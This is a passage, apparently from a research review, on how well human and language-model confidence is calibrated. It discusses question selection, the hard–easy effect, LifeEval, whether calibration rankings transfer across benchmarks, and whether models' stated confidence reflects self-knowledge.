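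After every 50 questions, the students in the first experiment also estimated how many they had got right. On the trivia, their confidence in single answers was far too high, but their estimates of the total were too low by only about one question on average. On the cities, they underestimated their score by about nine questions out of 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a single answer by thinking about cities, but judge a whole quiz by thinking of earlier quizzes, which were full of misleading questions.

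They compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes picks an untypical bottle to test him. The taster can be fairly sure about each wine and still expect to be wrong more often than his confidence implies.

Such confidence may not be sound. A person who knows that a quiz contains traps could lower their confidence in every answer and be better calibrated. The instructions in the second experiment told students that X% of the answers they gave X% confidence should be right, yet 67 of the 97 later estimated that some of their "100%" answers were wrong. Most explained that they had been certain each time, but knew that some answers would be wrong and couldn't tell which. So the choice of questions may create the gap, but the answerers still fail to allow for that choice.

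### Selection or difficulty?

The selected trivia questions were also much harder than the city questions, with 53% of answers right against 72%. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the hard–easy effect alone could explain the result. They had asked people to compare US states by population, voting rate and education. Accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49% respectively, and mean confidence was higher than accuracy. Juslin and colleagues count these questions as representative, so overconfidence had appeared even though no one had selected misleading questions. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky repeated the argument about difficulty in their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer.

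In the original study, Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation, that people find it easier to judge their knowledge of cities than of other subjects. They picked 50 city questions that had turned out to be as hard as the 50 trivia questions, and the students were just as overconfident on them. This suggests that the subject matter isn't responsible, but it can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because choosing questions that people got wrong changes both. The same applies to Humanity's Last Exam, which was made by keeping questions that leading models had failed.

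A better test needs hard questions that nobody could have selected for being misleading. Basketball predictions qualify because no one knows the result when the question is asked. In a 1987 study by David Ronis and Frank Yates, people got fewer basketball predictions right than general-knowledge questions, yet they were more overconfident on the general-knowledge questions. This is the reverse of the hard–easy effect, and it occurred in all three groups. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite it as support for their theory. Prediction-market questions like those in KalshiBench have the same advantage if the tester chooses them before the events and keeps all of them.

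Hoffrage, one of the theory's three authors, also tried to vary difficulty while keeping the sampling the same. He first compared questions about German and US cities, expecting his German students to find the US cities harder. They got 76% right on both but were less confident about the US cities, so they were overconfident by 3.8 points on the German questions and underconfident by 3.7 points on the US ones. A colleague suggested that not having heard of many US cities had helped the students, because they could choose the name they recognised.

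His second attempt worked. A hundred students compared pairs of famous people drawn from one list. "Who was born earlier?" was fairly easy, with 73.5% right, and "Who lived longer?" was hard, with 57.1% right. Mean confidence fell almost as much as accuracy, from 76.8% to 62.3%. The students were overconfident by 3.3 points on the easy set and 5.2 points on the hard one, so overconfidence differed by only about 2 points while accuracy differed by 16. They were still overconfident on both sets, so random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence.

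### How statistics can produce a hard–easy effect

Juslin and colleagues describe several ways the hard–easy effect can arise from sound judgments, and they argue that much of the effect is not psychological.

The ends of the confidence scale are one source of apparent overconfidence and underconfidence. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who should state 50% can err only upwards, and someone who should state 100% can err only downwards. Random slips in using the scale therefore look like overconfidence on very hard questions and underconfidence on very easy ones. In the extreme case, a person spreads their confidence ratings evenly over the whole scale, whatever the question. Their mean confidence is then always 75%, so they switch from overconfident to underconfident at 75% accuracy, which is about where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the turning point. Juslin and colleagues estimate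 that slips of a realistic size would put mean confidence 6 points above accuracy when accuracy is 50%, and 6 points below it when accuracy is 100%.

Another distortion comes from using the same accuracy figure twice, to group people and to calculate their calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy). Bad luck that lowers accuracy raises the gap by the same amount. Suppose four people all have 75% confidence and would get 75% right in the long run. On a short quiz, two are lucky and get 80%, and two are unlucky and get 70%. The lucky pair looks underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky pair overconfident by 5, although all four are perfectly calibrated.

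The remedy is to measure difficulty on one half of the questions and the gap on the other half. Accuracy and calibration error on ConfidenceBench also come from the same 200 questions, so luck may contribute to the correlation between them. The effect is probably small, because the models' accuracy ranges from 55% to 83%, far more than sampling error would produce.

Regression to the mean has a similar effect. Because confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, if a researcher picks out the sets of questions with the lowest accuracy, confidence on those sets will usually be low too, but less extremely so, which leaves confidence higher than accuracy. The opposite happens with the sets that have the highest accuracy. Some of this effect is measurement error that would disappear with more data. But some is real, since confidence may not adjust fully to difficulty, though Juslin and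 colleagues doubt that this should be called a bias in thinking.

### The 2000 review

To separate these effects from the effect of selection, Juslin and colleagues collected results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered representative ones. They counted questions as representative only if they were based on a random sample from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world.

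| | Selected | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Calibration gap | +9 points | +1 point |
| Gap on hard sets, matched at 65% accuracy | +10 points | +5 points |

Mean confidence was the same for both kinds of question, as the cue theory predicts, while accuracy was 8 points lower on the selected ones. The last row is the most direct response to Griffin and Tversky. At equal difficulty, selected questions still produced twice as much overconfidence as representative ones, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But hard representative questions also produced some overconfidence, and the comparison uses only 12 representative sets and 29 selected ones, from studies that differed in many other ways.

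Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove the statistical effects, using 17 representative sets from their own laboratory. Before correction, the gap rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Correcting for either the ends of the scale or the double use of accuracy reduced that to about 4 points, and correcting for both reduced it to 2, which was no longer statistically significant. The uncertainty was large, at ±2.7 points, and they warn that errors may build up when corrections are combined.

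They conclude that general-knowledge quizzes offer little or no evidence of a built-in human bias towards overconfidence. This is partly because no study they found with representative questions met their strict criterion that a real bias should appear even where accuracy is above 75%. However, in that range the ends of the scale push people towards underconfidence, which could hide a small real bias. There is therefore better evidence that question selection inflates overconfidence than that it explains all of it.

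### Showing a failure and estimating its rate

ConfidenceBench is a stress test, so it resembles the selected trivia more than the random cities. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is still severely overconfident on questions of this kind.

The test can't establish how often they happen in ordinary use. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the test questions where it states 90%. The quiz formula can be turned around to find its accuracy in use:

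Odds of being right in use = k × odds of being right on the test

If the writer didn't favour failures (k = 1), the model is also right 70% of the time in use, and its 90% confidence is much too high. If failures were five times as likely to get into the test, it is right 92% of the time in use, and its 90% confidence is about right. If they were ten times as likely, it is right 96% of the time and is underconfident. Ordinary questions might also be harder than the test in ways the writer didn't think of, which would put its accuracy in use below 70%. Nobody has measured k for ConfidenceBench, so its results are compatible with all of these possibilities.

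This arithmetic applies to a model whenever confident errors are more common among the test questions than among the questions people normally ask, whether or not the model thinks in cues as people may do. Gigerenzer and colleagues make the same point about eyesight. Testing people with pictures from a book of optical illusions would probably produce the most extreme overconfidence ever recorded, even though perception is generally reliable in everyday life.

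Rankings are somewhat safer than rates, but the choice of questions can distort them too. If the trick questions happen to exploit one model's habits more than another's, the first model will look worse than it would in use. A comparison of two models is fair only for the kind of question on the test, unless there is reason to think the choice of questions affected both equally.

### What a representative sample would require

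Juslin and colleagues' definition requires a tester to start with a population. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model's confidence might choose every X-ray it took last year. The tester would then draw cases at random, keep the routine ones, and use the same prompt that the radiologists will use. The tester would also have to keep cases where the right diagnosis is hard to establish, because dropping them would make the sample easier than the hospital's real work.

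The population of questions is hard to define. Hoffrage found that the reliability of cues changed with the population he chose. When he raised the minimum size of a German city from 100,000 to 300,000 inhabitants, one cue fell from 77% reliable to 0%, and the others changed by about 10 percentage points on average. Both lists are reasonable definitions of "German cities", and random pairs from either may not be typical of the comparisons people make in daily life. The questions that millions of users ask a chatbot are much more varied than a list of cities, and they change as people find new uses for it.

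A tester who knows how common each type of question is can measure the calibration gap separately for each type and average the results, giving more weight to the common types. ConfidenceBench gives each of its four categories a quarter of the questions, but it is hard to think of any use in which a quarter of all questions are unanswerable. Reweighting would fix those proportions, but not the selection of questions within each category. The questions about book passages, for example, are not a random sample of all such questions.

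Random sampling also takes many questions to find rare failures. If a model is wrong on 1% of the answers it gives with full confidence, a random sample of 200 such answers will contain two errors on average, and about one sample in eight will contain none. Estimating that 1% to within half a percentage point would take roughly 1,500 full-confidence answers, each checked against a verified correct answer. A writer who tries to provoke the failure may find it with a few dozen questions.

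## LifeEval and five other question sets: does calibration carry over from one test to another?

Few users can draw a random sample of their own questions and check every answer, so most have to rely on a published test and hope that a model's calibration there carries over to their own task. The study by Michael and colleagues allows a fairly direct check of this, because the same eleven models answered six different question sets. The team also preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses.

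### Eleven models, six sets

Five of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other six, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were chat models. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its stated confidence was the probability for the option it favoured.

In HaluEval, the model estimates how likely a supplied answer is to be right instead of answering the question itself. The prompt presents the supplied answer as the model's own. About half of the answers are false.

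Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. Their published tables imply lower figures, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is 9 points either way. The breakdown by question set, averaged here over the eleven models, is more informative. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

| Question set | Task | Questions kept | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
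|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 points |

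The 9-point average depends heavily on this mix. BoolQ and HaluEval supply more than two-thirds of the questions, and both produce overconfidence. A team that had used only SciQ and SAT-EN would have reported that language models are underconfident.

On the first four sets, accuracy ranged from 59% to 96% but mean confidence only from 82% to 92%, so the gap between them varies mostly because accuracy does. This looks like the hard–easy effect that psychologists found in people. However, the sets differ in subject, number of options and how the prompt asks for confidence, any of which could change the gap. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), for instance, found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, so HaluEval's framing may have added to its gap.

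The LSAT average also combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right, while the other seven models got 29% to 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The results cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the team dropped any puzzle to which even one model gave no usable answer. If the dropped puzzles were mainly the hardest ones, the full set would have been harder than these 86.

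### How LifeEval works

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty of a question without changing the task. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables, which record how many people survive to each age, supply the actual probability.

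In the paper's example, an American man has lived at least 25 years, and the model has to be within 5 years. The sample reply guesses 78, with 35% confidence. That guess is right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. According to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2022, out of 100,000 newborn boys, 97,963 reach the age of 25, 64,379 reach 73, and 35,557 reach 84. The chance that the guess is right is therefore:

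(64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963 = 0.294

So a confidence of 35% is 5.6 points too high.

An ordinary test would score this question 1 or 0, depending on whether a real man died within the range. Even with 200 such questions, luck alone would leave a standard error of about 3 points. LifeEval uses 0.294 as the score, which removes this luck and the upward bias it gives ECE on small tests. The team originally planned to score each prediction as right or wrong, and discloses the change.

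The same man and the same guess give four levels of difficulty. The figures below come from the life table by the same arithmetic.

| Allowed error | Chance that 78 is right | Best possible guess | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is right, so nobody has to judge how hard the question feels. The 5-year question has a difficulty of 0.653.

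The table's "actual" probability assumes that the death rates of 2022 will hold for a whole lifetime, but those rates will change over the decades that a man who is 25 now will live through. A model that allowed for medical progress would look miscalibrated.

### Confidence that moves too little

When a prediction had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With 20 years allowed, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The probability of being right rose by 82 percentage points while confidence rose by 46, so the models went from overconfident to underconfident.

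To measure this, the team fitted a line for each model relating its calibration gap on each question to the question's difficulty. The slope is the hard–easy coefficient. For a model whose guesses are close to the best possible, a coefficient of 0 means its confidence falls as fast as its chance of being right as questions get harder, and 1 means its confidence doesn't fall at all.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
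|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard–easy coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053. The coefficient doesn't separate the two types perfectly, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192. Without that model, the chat average would be 0.84.

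These results avoid several problems of other confidence tests. Ten of the eleven models had an accuracy between 53.0% and 54.6%, so accuracy can't explain why their ECEs ranged from 0.025 to 0.267. Difficulty comes from the life table rather than the models' results, so bad luck can't create a hard–easy effect. No question writer picked cases where the usual reasoning fails. The ends of the confidence scale may still contribute to the effect, as they do in people, but random errors would have to be very large to raise average confidence from about 10% to 34%.

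The life tables are public, though, and some models had probably memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning behind every answer, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22% of answers. The share was above 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that remembers the table can calculate its confidence from it. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole advantage of reasoning models, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of table values in only one of 751 answers and still had a coefficient of 0.180.

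A more serious concern is that LifeEval may not measure self-knowledge. The right confidence follows from population statistics and the margin in the prompt, so a model can work it out without knowing anything about its own weaknesses. On a logic puzzle, it has to judge whether its own reasoning went wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell by 55 points between SciQ and the LSAT puzzles. If its LifeEval coefficient of 0.18 applied to these tests, its calibration gap should have risen by about 10 points (0.18 × 55), but it rose by 44.

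The paper describes the hard–easy effect in AI as a new finding, but Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had already reported it in three older models. They compared high-school, college and expert questions in the same subjects. Llama-3-70B's accuracy in physics fell from 60% on high-school questions to 35% on expert ones, and its ECE rose from 0.284 to 0.470. If all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence fell only from about 88% to 82%. Xu and colleagues also found that the models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked their success.

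### Do rankings carry over?

Even if calibration gaps change with difficulty, the models might stay in the same order, which is all a buyer choosing between two of them would need. The correlations below use the per-model results that Michael and colleagues published. They are rough because there are only eleven models and most of the ECEs have just two decimal places.

The models rank in the same order from most to least overconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, except that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. The rank correlation for ECE between the two sets is 0.96.

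The ranking of models by ECE on BoolQ correlates negatively with the rankings on SciQ (−0.54) and SAT-EN (−0.63), so models with good calibration on true-or-false trivia tended to have worse calibration on the two easier sets. The rankings on LSAT-AR, HaluEval and LifeEval correlate moderately with one another, at 0.5 to 0.7. The average correlation across all 15 pairs of sets is only about 0.2.

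| ECE | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT-EN | LSAT-AR | HaluEval | LifeEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

o3 had the lowest ECE of all eleven models on BoolQ and the highest on SciQ, although it behaved the same way on both. Its mean confidence was 83% each time. On BoolQ it got 86% of the questions right, so 83% was close, but on SciQ it got 98% right and 83% was much too low. Most of the other models stated over 90% on both sets, which suited SciQ and was too high for BoolQ. So a model's usual level of confidence can carry over while its place in the calibration ranking reverses.

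This explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4 less well. It was slightly underconfident on LifeEval, but on HaluEval its stated confidence was 96% and only 52% of its answers were right, the worst result of the eleven. The stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 3.7, from the same company, was 60%. The two models' results on the other sets gave no reason to expect such a difference.

The ranking of methods for correcting a model's confidence can also change from one test to another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked several methods on one set of medical images and again on images from outside sources, where the equipment, the patients and the frequency of disease all differed. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive.

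Differences between subjects seem more stable than differences between models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on MMLU and found that their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied professional knowledge and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. That pattern was reliable across the models as a group, but the study had too few questions to show in which subjects any single model was strong or weak.

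### Other answer formats

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 1,500 questions from each of four datasets. Three are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a description). The fourth, TriviaQA, requires written answers.

Their main result is that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated 96% confidence on average and was right 23% of the time. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves most. But Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options would get 25%, so a fault in reading or marking its answers is a more likely explanation than ignorance. The other three models don't consistently fit the effect either, since the most accurate of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was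 more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall calibration. Ghosh and Panday credit it with adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of the question, because its confidence had a standard deviation of 41 points, but that figure is impossible. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of 86, the standard deviation can be at most √(14 × 86), or 34.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure is impossible too, so some of the recorded confidence values must be wrong.

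If the averages are roughly right despite this, Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident by 9 points on HellaSwag and overconfident by 8 points on MMLU. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both (83% and 80%), which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't determine the gap between confidence and accuracy. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence was 88% and its accuracy was 46%. Part of that gap may be marking error, because written answers are harder to mark automatically, as the misjudged Nobel Prize answer in the Metacognitive Probe showed.

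*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain award between two given years, and a wider range of years gives more right answers.

As the number of correct answers per question rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its stated confidence fell from 94.8% to 92.3%. It became less overconfident mainly because the questions got easier. Wang and colleagues also tested consistency, a method that asks the same question repeatedly and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. That share fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, so the method went from 3 points of overconfidence to 26 points of underconfidence. If a model asked for a headache drug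 names acetaminophen in some replies and ibuprofen in others, the method gives it a lower confidence score even though both answers are correct.

Consistency did much better in Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, which covers 685,000 long worked answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Across seven datasets, consistency was the only one of four methods that matched accuracy well. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and in chat-trained models it showed no correlation with accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the harder datasets. All of these questions have a single final answer that a program can check. Consistency needs that condition, and MACE removes it. The study therefore provides little evidence about essays or open-ended advice, even though the answers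 it covers are long.

Whether it is better to ask a model for its confidence or its uncertainty can depend on the question format. *CritiCal* (2025) had models rate either their confidence in a specific answer or their uncertainty about the question as a whole. Asking for confidence gave better calibration on multiple-choice questions, while asking for uncertainty gave better calibration on open-ended ones. The response scale matters as well. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence from three different response formats barely correlated.

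### Predicting one score from another

Three of the studies, among them the one by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes it a useful test case. The last column of the table gives the ECE the model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time, which is 1 minus its accuracy.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
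| SAT-EN | 99% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 98% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| LSAT-AR | 97% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| ARC | 92% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| HellaSwag | 89% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BoolQ | 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| MMLU | 82% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ConfidenceBench | 69% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LifeEval | 54% | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| HaluEval | 52% | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On most of the knowledge and reasoning sets, the last two columns nearly match. The very low ECE on the LSAT puzzles came mostly from getting the puzzles right, so it did not predict a low ECE on TriviaQA. Accuracy on a new set would have predicted the ECE on that set far better than the ECE on any earlier set would have.

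The shortcut fails on LifeEval and HaluEval, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its confidence a great deal, and partly fails on ConfidenceBench. LifeEval's prompt shows that the task is uncertain, and on HaluEval the model can check a supplied answer against a passage. ConfidenceBench may fall in between because it mixes ordinary questions with ones that look unanswerable. A low ECE on questions with visible uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a model is calibrated on questions where it has to notice a gap in its own knowledge.

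A user applying a published score to a new task should first check that the model is about as accurate there, and that the questions and answer format are similar. Models are about as accurate on SciQ as on SAT-EN, and the rankings on the two sets agree. The eleven models in the LifeEval study all date from 2025 or earlier. Accuracy alone may predict calibration less well for newer models, since Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence on ConfidenceBench.

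## Twenty models judging their own ability: does stated confidence show self-knowledge?

A model can be perfectly calibrated without any information specific to its own abilities. Suppose two models, C and D, can both identify the questions that are easy for language models in general. Each states 90% confidence on those questions and gets 90% right, and states 50% on the rest and gets half right. Both have an ECE of 0, and both tend to be more confident when they are right. But C and D state the same confidence as each other on every question, so a user could not use it to choose which of them to ask.

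Moran and Whiting (2026), both at the company Pareto AI, tested whether real models are like C and D in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define "individuated metacognition" as a model's ability to judge whether it will succeed on a particular question, in a way specific to that model and without attempting the question first.

### Yes-or-no confidence from 20 models

The study covered 20 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moran and Whiting took questions from six benchmarks and, in all but the legal one, withheld material that would have helped, such as the Wikipedia passage that comes with each SQuAD question. Before a model answered, they asked it to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without that help. They avoided percentages because models from different companies use percentage scales differently.

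A model's yes or no depends on how it ranks the questions by difficulty and on how hard a question must be before it says no. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically, but a cautious one says yes only to the easiest 30 and a bold one to the easiest 70. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.43. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each reply depends on whether a hidden score passes a cut-off, and estimates how closely the two models' hidden scores correlate. In this example, the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

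They then used factor analysis to look for common scales behind the correlations among all the models. The table shows the share of variation that the two largest factors account for.

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | General knowledge | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | Fourteen academic subjects | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench | Clauses in contracts | 36% | 31% |
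| SciCode | Scientific programming | 37% | 18% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | 36% | 21% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25% | 12% |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions, models largely share one sense of difficulty and differ mainly in their cut-offs. This fits MMLU-Pro best. On LegalBench the second factor is nearly as large as the first, and on SQuAD it is still substantial. Moran and Whiting suspect that the second factor is inflated by models that answer almost every question the same way, yes or no, because such replies carry little information. They treat the results on the three reasoning benchmarks as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

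Models seem to keep similar cut-offs from test to test. A model that answers yes unusually often on one set of questions tends to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. The Gemini models were the most overconfident family. The consistency across tests fits the LifeEval study, where o3 had the same mean confidence on two different sets. However, the 0.5 comes from five sets of replies on two benchmarks, three on MATH and two on SQuAD, so some of the correlations compare two versions of the same test.

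The models' shared judgment of which questions are hard is only partly right. On SQuAD, the correlation between judged and actual difficulty was 0.59. When Moran and Whiting kept only the questions on which 10% to 90% of the models said yes and 10% to 90% answered correctly, the correlation fell to 0.23. They conclude that the models can identify questions that nearly all of them will get right or wrong, but judge the rest poorly.

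Part of that fall is automatic, because removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation. Halving the spread of the difficulty scores would by itself lower the correlation from 0.59 to about 0.34. The paper also gives the size of the reduced set as 1,015 questions, although the full set had only 1,000. In a second version of the MATH test, models that had succeeded with the help of a worked solution judged whether they could have succeeded without it, and the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

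### Is the more confident model more likely to succeed?

The main test compares models two at a time to see whether a model that says it can answer a question does better than one that says it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It is high if the more confident model usually does better, and near 0 if confidence doesn't predict which model will do better.

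The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny. Covariance, a simpler measure of association, shows how this can happen even when each model's confidence is informative. Write c for a model's reply (1 for yes, 0 for no) and y for its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Then:

Cov(c_A − c_B, y_A − y_B) = Cov(c_A, y_A) + Cov(c_B, y_B) − Cov(c_A, y_B) − Cov(c_B, y_A)

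The first two terms reflect how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two how well it predicts the other model's. The total is near zero when A's confidence predicts B's results about as well as it predicts A's own. As a check, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping each reply together with its result. This preserves the first two terms and removes the last two. Except on MATH, the average τ was clearly higher than in the real data, so the models' confidence contained information, but nearly all of it was shared across models.

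Even the small remainder may not be self-knowledge. A model that always said it couldn't answer, and never did, would show a positive τ with any partner whose confidence was informative, without distinguishing one question from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH, the signal came from pairs in which one model had special training in reasoning and the other didn't. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, while pairs of the same type showed nothing significant. The replies showed that this was because reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, since their definition rules out attempting the question. A confidence figure that comes from trying might still satisfy a user, but producing it can take as much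 computation as answering, which defeats the purpose if the figure is meant for choosing a model before generating an answer. Moran and Whiting detected these attempts with a rough rule based on signs such as equations and numbered steps, which they checked by hand on a sample.

Yes-or-no replies limit what the study can rule out, because they don't record degrees of confidence. A model that would have stated 95% and one that would have stated 60% would both reply yes. The models also judged themselves before answering, whereas in ConfidenceBench a model states its confidence together with an answer, which it can check.

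To measure confidence more finely, Moran and Whiting asked a few typical models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies. The average of all the models' single replies still predicted a model's success better than this share in six of seven cases, and about equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.62 for its own replies and 0.75 for the group's. The comparison slightly favors the group because averaging over many models removes noise, but there is no sign here that a model's replies contain information about its own ability that the group's replies lack.

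### Other evidence on self-knowledge

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a different method. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were trained to predict which MMLU questions they and each other would get right. They had no advantage in predicting their own results, and Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

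However, there is some evidence that models have self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. Across all questions, probes trained on another model's activity did about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide a model's private knowledge about itself. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own activity was the better guide by about 5% for facts, but not for mathematics. The main experiments used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

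*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own decisions helped others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. This finding is about behaviour rather than correctness, but together with the probes it suggests that "no signs" is too strong a claim about self-knowledge in general. A model may contain private information that does not reach its yes-or-no reply.

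### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated where stated confidence comes from in the company's model Gemma 3 27B. They found a confidence signal that forms straight after the answer, before the model begins to write its rating. When they copied this signal from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also explained variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not. At least in this model, the rating seems to reflect a real evaluation of the answer.

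That evaluation may not estimate the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' internal probabilities.

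Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, typically by 0.20 in AUROC. For internal probabilities, the difference was about 0.02. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with the internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but hardly predicted correctness. The same mismatch appeared in four reasoning models. High stated confidence may therefore partly reflect the model's readiness to commit to its answer, which is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is true.

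Internal probabilities also depend on how the tester reads them, so they are not necessarily the true confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and stated confidence of five small models fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its probability. The probability averaged 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

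Changing how the internal probability was read also changed how it ranked answers. Its average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, overtaking stated confidence, which stayed at 0.70. The better signal clearly switched in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kumaran's comparison used probabilities read when the model chose its answer, which resembles the reading that gave the higher AUROC here.

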